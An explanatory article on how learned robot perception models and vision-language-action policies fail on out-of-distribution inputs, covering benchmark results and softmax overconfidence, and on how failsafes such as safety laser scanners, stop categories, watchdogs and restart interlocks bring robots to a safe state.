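# Out-of-distribution inputs and failsafe design in deployed robots

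## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what is a failsafe?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data a model was trained on, which makes the model's output unreliable. A failsafe is any part of a robot meant to bring it to a safe state when something goes wrong. The term "out-of-distribution" comes from machine learning, while "failsafe" comes from safety engineering and long predates learned models. Both matter for robots that depend on learned models to interpret camera images or select movements, because these robots will eventually receive images unlike any in their training data.

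### One robot from sensor to motor

The MiR1200 Pallet Jack, made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), is a driverless truck that carries pallets of up to 1,200 kg around warehouses. According to Machine Design's *AI-Powered Pallet Jack Detects Warehouse Obstacles*, it detects obstacles from floor level to overhead with sensors that include five colour cameras, a 3D lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and safety scanners.

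*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous machine into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. On a warehouse truck, the sensors deliver images and distances, and a perception model turns these into a list of objects with positions, such as a pallet two metres ahead and slightly askew. A planner computes a path and a speed from that list, and low-level controllers convert the path into commands for the drive and steering motors. The paper places learned components in the "understand" and "decide" steps. The learned component that the MiR1200's maker advertises is the pallet detector, which was trained on more than 1.2 million real and synthetic images, according to Robotics & Automation News (2024).

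Other robots don't have this division. They use a learned policy, which is a single trained model that turns sensor readings into robot actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. These robots have no separate list of objects between camera and motor that an engineer can inspect.

The safety circuit runs in parallel with this chain. The MiR1200 has three safety laser scanners, which detect people on all sides of the truck, according to MiR (2025). Each scanner sweeps a laser through one plane. When any object enters a set area, called the protective field, the circuit stops the truck without classifying the object, whatever path the planner has computed. According to MiR's *General safety precautions* for a pallet robot, these scanners are the only safety-rated sensors. A part is safety-rated when engineers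 have designed and assessed it to keep its rate of dangerous failure below a limit in a standard. MiR's *Safety functions overview* gives a rate of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop of another model, the MiR250, or about one dangerous failure in 18 million hours.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data has no agreed definition. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that authors often leave the definition implicit and that it varies with the problem. Engineers also use the term as a catch-all explanation when a model fails in the field. Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that this loose usage conflates.

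One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers collected the training data and those in which the robot works. Write *x* for an input, such as an image, and *y* for the correct output, such as the label "tree". The training examples are pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from a probability distribution P_train, and the robot at work meets pairs drawn from P_test. A shift has occurred when P_test differs from P_train. It can take several forms, which Sinha and colleagues illustrate mostly with an imagined delivery drone:

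- In a covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and correct output stays the same: p(*x*) changes and p(*y* | *x*) does not. Engineers train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night.
- In a label shift the frequency of the outputs changes, but each kind of object looks as it did before: p(*y*) changes and p(*x* | *y*) does not. A pedestrian detector goes into service in a country with more pedestrians on the streets.
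- In a concept shift the process that links input to output changes. The drone's actuators wear out, so that the same motor command produces a different motion, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes dangerously inaccurate.

These differences affect how easily a shift can be detected as it happens. Night images look different from day images, so comparing new inputs with old ones can reveal the shift. The commands sent to a worn actuator may look ordinary, so the same comparison may miss the wear. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for measuring a model's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs generally apply only to covariate shifts.

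Covariate shifts can have mundane causes. Hodge and colleagues list heavier rain or fog than the designers anticipated, a camera that has begun to blur, a loose sensor mounting that vibrates, and a software module designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit. Gaps in the original data have the same effect, and some gaps exist because the data are too expensive or dangerous to collect.

The other idea, which Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, does not require a distribution shift. It concerns which inputs a particular model can be trusted on. Because a training set is finite, it may contain few or no examples of some rare inputs, and the model may predict badly on them even when P_test equals P_train. Strictly speaking, such inputs are in-distribution, but for practical purposes they count as OOD because a bad prediction is just as harmful to the robot.

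Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to draw a related boundary, based on the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers must show that the machine is safe. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. A detector can also miss a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model fails on that sign. All three cases count as OOD in Hodge and colleagues' broad usage, but the remedies differ. Keeping the car in Europe avoids the Chinese sign, but the other two cases require more data or a different training run.

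A warehouse truck also has an operational design domain, though its maker states it in plainer language. MiR specifies a clean, dry floor, no slope at full load, and even, steady lighting for the MiR1200, and warns that strong directional light can cause the robot to detect obstacles that do not exist. MiR does not attribute these false detections to the learned detector, and they could equally come from the sensors. The specification also lists transparent, glossy and reflective materials among those the robot cannot detect reliably. This is a different kind of limit from an OOD input, because adding glass walls to the training set would not stop laser light from passing through clear glass.

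### Whether the robot fails

Machine learning research usually measures the damage from a shift by how much a model's accuracy drops on a set of test images. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for robotics, because the model is one component among many and what matters is whether the robot as a whole fails. In their drone example, the vision model may miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed or a nearby tree. An accuracy score counts these misses equally, even though missing the bird is unlikely to cause a collision and missing the tree may well cause one. An alarm that responds only to how unfamiliar an input is could therefore interrupt the flight for many distant birds and still miss the tree.

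The same reasoning applies to the pallet truck, where the outcomes of similar perception errors depend on what else on the truck could catch them. If the perception model fails to detect a person standing in the aisle, the truck still stops because the person's legs cross the plane of the safety scanner. If the model misses the forks of a parked forklift, the outcome may be worse, because forks can lie below that plane. MiR cautions that only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors can potentially detect obstacles above or below the plane, and none of these sensors is safety-rated.

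Robots also violate the assumption behind ordinary accuracy figures that test inputs are independent of one another. Developers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all sorts of weather. But a vehicle on a single trip may drive through the same fog for an hour, and an error caused by the fog can recur in frame after frame instead of averaging out. Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive missed detections will cause a failure, and how a robot could anticipate that point. At high speed, a single missed detection can be enough. A robot can also cause a distribution shift itself. If engineers gather data with a slow, cautious drone and then fly it aggressively, other aircraft will react in ways that the training data do not contain.

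Sinha and colleagues offer a research agenda with imagined robots and no experiment. They concede that the early tools for monitoring a whole robot are often heuristic or impossible to verify under a distribution shift. It is much easier to score a model on test images than to estimate how often a drone will hit a tree. Their main point still holds, however. A robot must always take some action, even when its software has flagged the model's output as unreliable, so a warning about an out-of-distribution input is of little use until someone has decided what the robot does next.

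### Failsafes and stops

A robot's fallback is what it does after an alarm. In factories and warehouses, the usual fallback is to stop. The simplest failsafe that can stop a robot is a safety interlock, a fixed link from a sensor or switch to the drives that allows motion only while a condition holds, such as a gate being closed or a protective field being empty. A failsafe can also be a learned or rule-based model whose output determines whether the robot may keep moving.

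Safety engineers distinguish stops by what triggers them. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, and work can resume once the cause is gone. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and the machine stays still until someone resets it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both, and the emergency stop must be independent. ABB, a maker of industrial robot arms, defines an emergency stop as a state that takes precedence over all other robot controls and removes drive power. To restart the robot, an operator must reset the button and then press a second one to switch the motors on.

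The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power. The table follows Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* and *Glossary*, which describe how that company's arms behave.

| Stop category | Power to the drives | Motion of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm may leave its programmed path |
| 1 | Cut once the arm stands still | The arm brakes under control along its programmed path |
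| 2 | Stays on | The arm brakes under control and holds its position |

A category 0 stop does not depend on the motors or their controller, so it is the natural response to a fault in either. A category 1 stop is more controlled but requires working drives.

Stops with the same name can belong to different categories. On a Universal Robots arm, a light curtain or scanner triggers a category 2 protective stop, from which the arm can restart automatically. The MiR250 enters a category 0 protective stop when it exceeds its speed limit. The power goes off, spring-applied brakes engage, and someone must press a restart button. Emergency stops also vary: Universal Robots uses category 1, MiR uses category 0 on the MiR250, and ABB sets its arms to category 0 by default, with category 1 as an option. Category 2 would not meet ABB's definition of an emergency stop because the drives keep their power.

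### Three ways to fail

Failsafes can break too, and how a part fails determines whether anyone is in danger. The failure may stop the robot, leave the part working at reduced capacity, or go unnoticed.

The vocabulary for this is untidy. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the definitions in use and found them inconsistent. They cite one work that reserves "fail-safe" for a system whose designers meant it never to fail, which is nearly the reverse of the common meaning. Their own scheme starts from the safe state, a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f* they assign the system a value *o*(*f*):

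- *o*(*f*) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function;
- *o*(*f*) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but no longer performs its function;
- *o*(*f*) = −1 otherwise.

A system with the value 0 is fail-safe in the strict sense if it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined, safe condition. Spring-applied brakes do this because their springs clamp the brakes when the power fails. A system with the value 1 is fail-operational if it performs as well as before and fail-degraded if it performs less well. A car engine's "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. A system with the value −1 is fail-unsafe.

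Failing without notice is one way to reach that last value. For example, a scanner that freezes and keeps reporting an empty field won't trigger the rest of the machine to stop. The term "fail-silent" normally means that a faulty part gives no output at all, which other parts of the machine can be built to react to, so it doesn't describe the frozen scanner. Stolte and colleagues drop the term.

The labels apply only to a particular fault and a particular level of the machine. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car steered electronically by two motors on one steering rack. After a fault, motor A exerts no torque, so it is fail-safe. If motor B alone can supply all the torque needed for steering, the steering system is fail-operational. If motor B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. If it supplies less than that, the car is fail-unsafe, even though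 motor A failed as designed.

An OOD input fits awkwardly into this scheme because nothing has broken. Stolte and colleagues limit their definitions to faults, and they presume that the designers have specified the system sufficiently and considered all of its technical limits. A system without faults is therefore assumed to be operational and safe. A drone with a daytime vision model would meet that standard at night even if it missed a tree, because its camera works and its processor runs the model correctly. The error is a failure without notice, and the model's confidence score may not reveal it, since image classifiers are often confidently wrong on OOD data.

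## What does a learned model do with an input unlike its training data?

A learned model is a function from numbers to numbers, so it computes an output for any camera image of the right size, whether the image shows a pallet, mud on the lens or nothing at all. It has no built-in way to reject unfamiliar images. To keep a robot from acting on one, its designers must add a part, such as a detector of unfamiliar input or a stop circuit.

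A learned policy also produces an output for any input. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that returns an "action chunk", a short sequence of movement commands. It generates the chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they resemble movements in the training data, so it returns commands whatever the images contain. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced every camera image in a simulator with a black frame. The policies they tested still output commands but completed almost no tasks.

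A robot can freeze even when its input resembles its training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, includes 200 simulated attempts by one policy to turn a cup upside down. In 89 of them, the arm never left its starting position. The scenes were of the kind the policy had trained on, and the freezing did not occur when the team made them less familiar.

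### Confidence in the wrong label

Many perception models choose from a fixed list of labels. The network first computes a raw score *z* for each label. A formula called softmax then converts the *K* scores into confidences:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The confidences always add up to 1, so an object that fits none of the labels still has 100% to distribute among them. Suppose that a warehouse truck's classifier has three labels and that someone has left a stepladder in the aisle, an object absent from the training images. The slats look a little like those of a pallet, and the network produces these scores:

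| Label | Raw score *z* | exp(*z*) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| Forklift | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| Person | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

The truck's software now lists a pallet with 93.6% confidence. A rule that discards detections below 80% would keep this one.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from each score in the table gives −5, −8 and −9. All three exponentials shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the confidence in "pallet" is still 93.6%. The confidence reflects how far the best label's score is ahead of the others, but not whether any label fits the input. Doubling the original scores to 10, 4 and 2 widens the differences and raises the confidence to 99.7%.

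Unknown objects don't always produce high confidence. If the three scores were equal, each label would get a third. But ordinary training doesn't push the network toward equal scores for a stepladder, because every training image had a correct label on the list. Researchers have tried to fix this with different network designs, extra terms in the training objective, and calibration, which adjusts confidences until they match the model's actual error rate. Sinha and colleagues note that confidences are generally hard to keep calibrated under a distribution shift, which is when a robot would need them most.

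### Cues that no longer hold

A model can also fail because it relies on features that only happened to accompany the right answer in training. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot that identifies cooking utensils partly by the kitchen around them and then encounters a pan on a sofa. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training images. If every pan in those images sits in a kitchen, tiles and worktops predict "pan" about as well as the pan's shape does. A model that uses the tiles therefore scores just as well, and the fault doesn't show until the robot encounters a pan outside a kitchen.

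For robot arms, the misleading cue is often an object's usual position. Fei and colleagues tested this in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm does tabletop tasks such as picking up a can of soup. For five of the ten policies they tested, adding extra objects to the table reduced success only slightly, which suggests that the policies had learned to pick out the target. Success dropped much further when they moved the target. They then changed the instruction, asking for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to fetch alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the soup. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with a full one.

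*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a similar result on physical robots. The testers moved the target a short distance and put a different object in its old place. Both policies then succeeded far less often, although π0.5 (an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence) found the displaced target in one of the recorded attempts.

### Compounding errors

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a robot arm's mistakes affect its later inputs, because each movement changes what its camera will show. Most learned policies imitate demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task, so the training data mostly contain situations that a competent operator reached. Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left on its way to a cup. The cup now appears further to the right than in most demonstrations, so the next command is slightly less accurate and takes the gripper to a position that is even rarer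 in the data. Action chunks can make this worse, since the arm carries out several movements before the policy processes another image.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let a task take *T* = 100 steps, and let the policy make an error with probability *ε* = 0.001 at each step as long as the situation is familiar. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected number of wrong steps would be *εT* = 0.1. At the other extreme, a single error puts the robot in unfamiliar territory and every step after it is wrong too. An error at the first step then spoils 100 steps, an error at the second spoils 99, and so on. The expected number is approximately

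*ε*(100 + 99 + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2 ≈ 5,

or fifty times as many. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and roughly quadruples the second. Real policies lie somewhere in between, because they can recover from some errors. Training data that include recoveries should help, and Ai and colleagues deliberately trained π0.7 on failed attempts and on the runs of earlier models as well as on good demonstrations.

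*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, lists compounding errors and distribution shift among the problems that undermine learned policies in use. Direct measurements of compounding are harder to find. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reran six released policies on LIBERO, and five of them did worst on the group of long tasks. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 98.3% of trials in one group of short tasks and 91.4% in the long group. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but long tasks also demand more planning, and Wang and colleagues caution that success rates alone cannot separate the two causes.

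### Success rates in simulation

LIBERO-Plus is the most widely used test of how such policies perform under altered conditions. It takes the LIBERO tasks and changes one of seven things: the main camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background textures, the object layout, the instruction's wording, or the image quality. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test has 10,030 altered scenes, with between 1,076 and 1,601 for each kind of change. A policy trains only on the unaltered tasks and gets one attempt at each altered scene.

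The table gives success rates in per cent for five policies. The first three rows come from Fei and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues, who averaged three complete runs.

| Policy | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
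| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 74.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 86.5 |

Changes in geometry reduce success the most. Across the six policies Wang and colleagues tested, average success was 58% after a camera change and 60% after a change of starting pose, but 95% under altered light. Their explanation is that a darker or yellower image still shows the cup in the same place, whereas moving the camera changes the relation between where the cup appears in the image and where the arm must go. A changed starting pose also puts the arm in a position the demonstrations never covered, as a compounding error might.

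Lighting has a small effect partly because many newer policies have a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less with the lighting. OpenVLA has only an overview of the table, and altered light cut its success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the overview camera, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a different simulation benchmark, also supports this explanation. Its policies kept a success rate of 90–100% under moving shadows, colour shifts and 500-fold changes in brightness. They tolerated some displacement of the outside camera, but successful runs mostly required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position.

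Individual figures in these tables deserve some caution. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists two results for π0 under camera changes, 13.8% and, in a rerun, 61.0%. A gap that large must be due in good part to how the testers trained and configured the model. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because Wang and colleagues also found camera and starting pose to be the weak points in their independent reruns.

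High scores on the unaltered tasks don't show which policies are robust. Wang and colleagues' six policies all scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on those tasks, but between 70.7% and 85.3% on average once the testers changed the scene. The policy that scored highest on the unaltered tasks fell to 73.9%. A success rate also doesn't distinguish between dropping a can and driving an arm into the table, since both count as failures. Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't account for how severe collisions are or how close people are, and that nobody should use them to justify running a robot unsupervised.

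### Tests on physical robots

Physical tests are slower, so the numbers of trials are much smaller. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports ten trials per task and condition with π0.5 on two tasks, moving a cucumber and handing over a flower. The testers changed the lighting, covered the table with a checkered cloth, or added objects that had nothing to do with the task. Successes out of ten were:

| Task | Normal | Changed light | Checkered cloth | Extra objects |
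|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Flower | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

With ten trials, chance could easily explain a fall from nine successes to seven, but much less easily a fall from nine to two. The simulated π0.5 in the earlier table lost less than one percentage point when the background changed, so the tablecloth result is a reason not to treat simulated scores as forecasts for a real table. However, the trials covered only two tasks on one set-up.

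Camera position matters on physical robots as well. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested policies from camera positions absent from the training data. On a task with a headphone stand, a policy trained on a mixture of several camera views succeeded in 5 of 30 trials. A training method designed for the problem raised that to 14. The task required the gripper to line up precisely with a thin object, and depth is hard to judge from a new angle. On an easier task, closing or opening a laptop lid, the same method succeeded in all 30 trials.

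In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the light and cameras fixed and changed the tasks. They trained seven policies on the same 500 demonstrations with a low-cost arm inside a photographer's light box. They then tested each policy once on each of 50 familiar scenes and 40 new ones, in which objects had new colours or shapes or the instruction gave a new number of repetitions. On the eight tasks that appear in both sets, π0.5 succeeded in 22 of 40 familiar scenes and 14 of 40 new ones, while π0 succeeded in 14 and 12 respectively.

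Huang and colleagues conclude that three of the pretrained models handled new colours and shapes about as well as familiar ones. Their results support this for π0, which succeeded 11 times out of 25 in both cases, and for a smaller model, SmolVLA, which rose from 8 successes to 11. But π0.5 fell from 17 to 12. Every policy did badly at counting. When told to shake a pepper shaker an unfamiliar number of times, the policies kept shaking and failed to put it back on the table.

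An entire laboratory can be unfamiliar to a policy. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) installed a version of π0 that its developers had already adapted to the type of robot arm the team used, but it had no successes in preliminary trials. The team had to train it further on 20 demonstrations from their own set-up before they could use it. A related model, π0-FAST, had some successes there without extra training.

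### What broad training changes

Policies trained on large and varied data lose less performance on unfamiliar inputs, which is the main evidence against a bleak reading of these results. Sinha and colleagues observed in 2022 that training on such data was often the most effective remedy for distribution shift in machine learning generally. With many kitchens, tables and camera angles in the data, fewer scenes are unfamiliar, and a cue such as a particular tiled wall no longer predicts the right action.

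*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* is the most careful physical test of this idea among the works discussed here. The Toyota team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of its own tasks. It then fine-tuned them on single tasks and compared them with policies of the same design trained only on the single task. The team ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

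Overall, the pretrained and fine-tuned policies did better than the single-task ones, and in simulation their advantage grew when conditions changed. Among tasks from the pretraining data, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 in simulation under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under a distribution shift. On physical robots they were clearly better on 2 of 3 tasks under normal conditions and 2 of 5 under a shift, which is too few tasks to show a trend. Pretraining without fine-tuning gave no overall advantage, though the team later found a data-processing error that may have hurt those policies' performance. Even with broad training, success still fell on most tasks when conditions changed.

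Physical Intelligence makes larger claims for its newer model, π0.7. Ai and colleagues report that it follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training data. It also folded a T-shirt, they report, on a type of robot for which the data contained no laundry folding, and did so as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling that robot. However, the developer was testing its own product, and the robot had help with some of the new tasks. For example, a person could talk it through the steps of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer.

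A policy's performance on unfamiliar inputs depends on more than the amount of robot data it was trained on. *ΔWAM* describes a policy without large-scale robot pretraining that reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly above the 85.7% it lists for the pretrained π0.5. During training, this policy also predicts future video, with extra weight on the parts of the scene that the arm's movements affect, which makes it less likely to learn irrelevant details such as the wallpaper. *Flex-π* (2026) reports scoring about ten points higher than Qwen-RobotManip, a rival policy that reached 78.3% without its pretraining corpus of roughly 38,100 hours. Flex-π's corpus is 76 times smaller.

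The best of these 2026 scores are close to 90%, compared with π0's 54% overall in its original test and 69% in the rerun. A policy at that level still fails in about one altered scene in eight, even though it was trained on the unaltered versions of the same tasks.

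## How does a safety interlock stop a robot that does not understand what it sees?

A safety interlock can stop a robot without identifying the object in its way. On a driverless truck, the safety laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. If a surface lies inside the protective field, the scanner switches off two electrical signals. A safety controller then prevents the motors from turning the wheels, and the brakes hold the truck. None of these steps involves the perception model.

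### Measuring distance with light

The S3000 is a safety laser scanner for driverless vehicles and fixed machines, made by the German sensor company SICK. According to its manual, SICK's *S3000 Safety laser scanners* (2025), it sends out infrared pulses lasting about three billionths of a second and times their return. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance *d* is half the travel time Δ*t* multiplied by the speed of light *c*:

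*d* = *c*Δ*t*/2

A pulse returns from an object 1.5 m away after 10 nanoseconds. An error of one nanosecond would shift the result by 15 cm.

A rotating mirror sweeps the pulses through a 190° sector, one every half or quarter of a degree. At half-degree spacing, neighbouring beams are about 35 mm apart at 4 m. An engineer draws the protective field on a computer in whatever shape the machine needs, and the scanner stores it. The scanner then only has to compare each measured distance with the distance to the edge of the field in that direction.

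The scanner must detect an object in at least two scans before it triggers a stop, which takes at least 60 milliseconds. Engineers can raise the number to 16 scans so that a puff of dust is less likely to stop the truck, but this increases the response time to 480 milliseconds. A truck moving at 1.5 m/s travels another 0.63 m in the extra time.

### Why loss of signal means stop

While the field is empty, the scanner holds both of its outputs at about 24 volts. When it detects an object, both drop to zero. The truck may move only while the voltage is present, so a cut cable, a loose plug or an unpowered scanner stops it just as a person in the field would. If the scanner instead sent a voltage only when it detected something, a cut cable would produce the same signal as an empty field.

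There are two outputs because a transistor can fail in the "on" position and supply 24 volts permanently. The controller stops the truck if either signal disappears, so one stuck output does no harm as long as the other works. However, a stuck output produces no symptoms while the field is empty, so it could go unnoticed for months, until the second output fails too.

The scanner therefore tests its outputs as it runs. Every few tenths of a second, it switches them off for up to 300 microseconds and checks that the voltage falls. If an output fails to switch off, the scanner detects the fault and keeps at least one output off, which stops the truck. The test pulses must not stop the truck, so SICK tells engineers to choose a controller that ignores such short gaps.

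A simple estimate shows what the second channel and the tests contribute. Suppose that each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, a rate of *λ* = 10⁻⁶ per hour. An interlock with one channel fails at that rate. With two independent channels and a test every *T* hours, both must fail between the same two tests, which happens at a rate of about

*λ*²*T*.

With one test a year (*T* = 8,760 hours), this is 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, about 114 times lower than with a single channel. With several tests a second, it is negligible. The remaining danger is a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a voltage surge, disables both channels. If 2% of a channel's failures were of this kind, they would add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, however often the channels were tested.

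ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, therefore has separate requirements for failures with a common cause. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, designers may protect either the components or the system around them against overvoltage. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides formulas for calculating one- and two-channel designs more exactly, based on models that track the probability of each combination of working and failed parts.

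### Removing torque and applying the brakes

The two signals go to a safety controller, a small computer with duplicated circuits that combines them with other inputs, such as the emergency stop button. On simple machines, the scanner can switch the power directly through two contactors, heavy relays in the motor's supply line. The contactors are wired one after the other, so opening either one cuts the power.

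A contactor's contacts can weld together, which leaves the circuit closed even after the control signal stops. The S3000 can check for this through a return wire from each contactor. After every interruption of the field, and before the machine restarts, it verifies that the contactors have opened. If one hasn't, the outputs stay off.

Many newer machines use a function called safe torque off instead. An electric drive turns its motor by switching current through the windings thousands of times a second. Safe torque off blocks the signals that control this switching, so the motor can't produce torque even if the planner still commands full speed. But cutting torque doesn't stop a moving truck, which would coast or roll down a slope. Something must also slow the truck, and the spring-applied brakes then hold it.

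The order of these steps depends on the stop category. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, for a driverless vehicle from Omron, describes a category 1 stop without using the term. When an object enters the protective field, the vehicle decelerates at the maximum allowed rate, and only then removes power from its motors and engages the brakes. This should be rare, because the vehicle normally slows down for an obstacle or plans a path around it before the safety lasers trigger a stop.

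### Watchdogs and impossible inputs

A part that freezes with its output on is harder to detect than one that loses power. Safety controllers detect such freezes with a watchdog timer, a counter that runs independently of the main program. The program must reset the counter at regular intervals, for instance every 10 milliseconds. If the program hangs, the counter reaches its limit and the watchdog switches the outputs off.

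The same principle works between devices. A controller that receives scanner data over a network can require a fresh message within a set time and stop the truck if none arrives. Each message needs a running number or a time stamp, because a faulty network device could otherwise repeat an old "field empty" message indefinitely. A watchdog detects when a program stops running on schedule, but a program that computes the wrong answer on schedule will keep resetting it.

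The S3000 also treats some missing measurements as a fault. It needs reflections from at least 90° of its surroundings, such as from a building's walls, and reports an error if it gets none. It monitors its front screen for dirt and can report dazzle from a strong light. Without these checks, a blinded scanner could be mistaken for one facing an empty room.

Its control inputs follow a similar rule. Each input can use two wires that must carry opposite values, so 1 and 0 means one thing and 0 and 1 means another. If both wires carry the same value, the scanner registers an error. Two wires have only four possible combinations, so the scanner's designers could list them all and treat two as errors. The same approach would not work for the image classifier that had to call a stepladder a pallet, a forklift or a person, because a camera can produce a practically unlimited number of images.

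### Restarting

Someone can still be in danger after the protective field clears. For example, if a scanner guards the entrance to a robot arm's work area, a person can walk through the field and stand next to the arm, where the scanner can't detect them. If the arm restarted as soon as the field was clear, it could hit that person.

A restart interlock keeps the outputs off until someone presses a reset button. SICK requires one wherever a person could leave the field in the direction of the hazard, or could stand undetected in the danger area. The button must be outside the danger area, out of reach of anyone inside it, and where the operator can see the whole area. DGUV adds that the controller must check for a change in the button's signal. A button that someone has taped down then has no effect.

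Trucks usually restart automatically after a delay, which engineers can set between 2 and 60 seconds on the S3000. SICK permits automatic restart only if the scanner can detect a person everywhere in the danger area. Omron's vehicle waits at least two seconds, checks that it has room to manoeuvre and plans a path around the obstacle. If it finds no path, it abandons the job and waits for a new one.

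### How long the protective field must be

The field must be long enough for the truck to stop before it reaches whatever has just entered. Let *v* be the speed, *t* the reaction time of the scanner and controls, *a* the deceleration and *m* a safety margin. During the reaction time the truck continues at full speed and covers *vt*. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The required length is therefore

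*L* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

The table uses a reaction time of 0.25 s, a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m.

| Speed (m/s) | Reaction distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Margin (m) | Field length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.20 | 2.70 |

Tripling the speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s triples the reaction distance but multiplies the braking distance by nine.

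SICK's margin starts with a general supplement of 100 mm. A truck with less than 120 mm of ground clearance normally needs another 150 mm, because the scanner detects a person's leg and the foot extends further forward. If there are reflectors within a metre behind the edge of the field, engineers must add 200 mm for measurement errors. They must also allow for brakes that weaken with wear. The first two supplements total 250 mm, so a margin of 0.2 m would be slightly too small for many low-built trucks.

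The calculation also assumes that a person will notice the danger and stand still, so SICK counts only the vehicle's speed. At 1.5 m/s, the truck in the table needs 1.75 seconds to stop. Someone who kept walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.8 m in that time and could walk into it while it was still moving.

For fixed machines, the calculation uses the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 m/s by standard. For a scanner guarding an entrance, SICK adds 0.85 m for a person's outstretched arm. If a robot arm takes 0.5 s to stop and the scanner responds in 0.09 s, the field must be at least 1.6 × 0.59 + 0.85 ≈ 1.79 m from the nearest dangerous point.

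The formula also depends on the brakes performing as expected. Suppose that spilled oil halves the deceleration to 0.5 m/s² and the truck is moving at 1.5 m/s with its field of 1.70 m. An object at the edge of the field triggers the stop on time, but the truck hits it at 0.96 m/s. Every component has worked, but the engineers calculated the field for a different floor. An interlock can therefore face conditions its designers did not plan for, even though it contains no learned model.

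### Why the field changes with speed

A truck with only one field would be either hardly usable or unsafe. With a fixed field of 1.70 m, it would stop well short of every rack and charging station and couldn't approach a pallet to pick it up. With a fixed field of 0.45 m, it could do these jobs at low speed. But at its full speed of 1.5 m/s, it would cover 0.375 m before the brakes took effect and hit an obstacle at 1.45 m/s.

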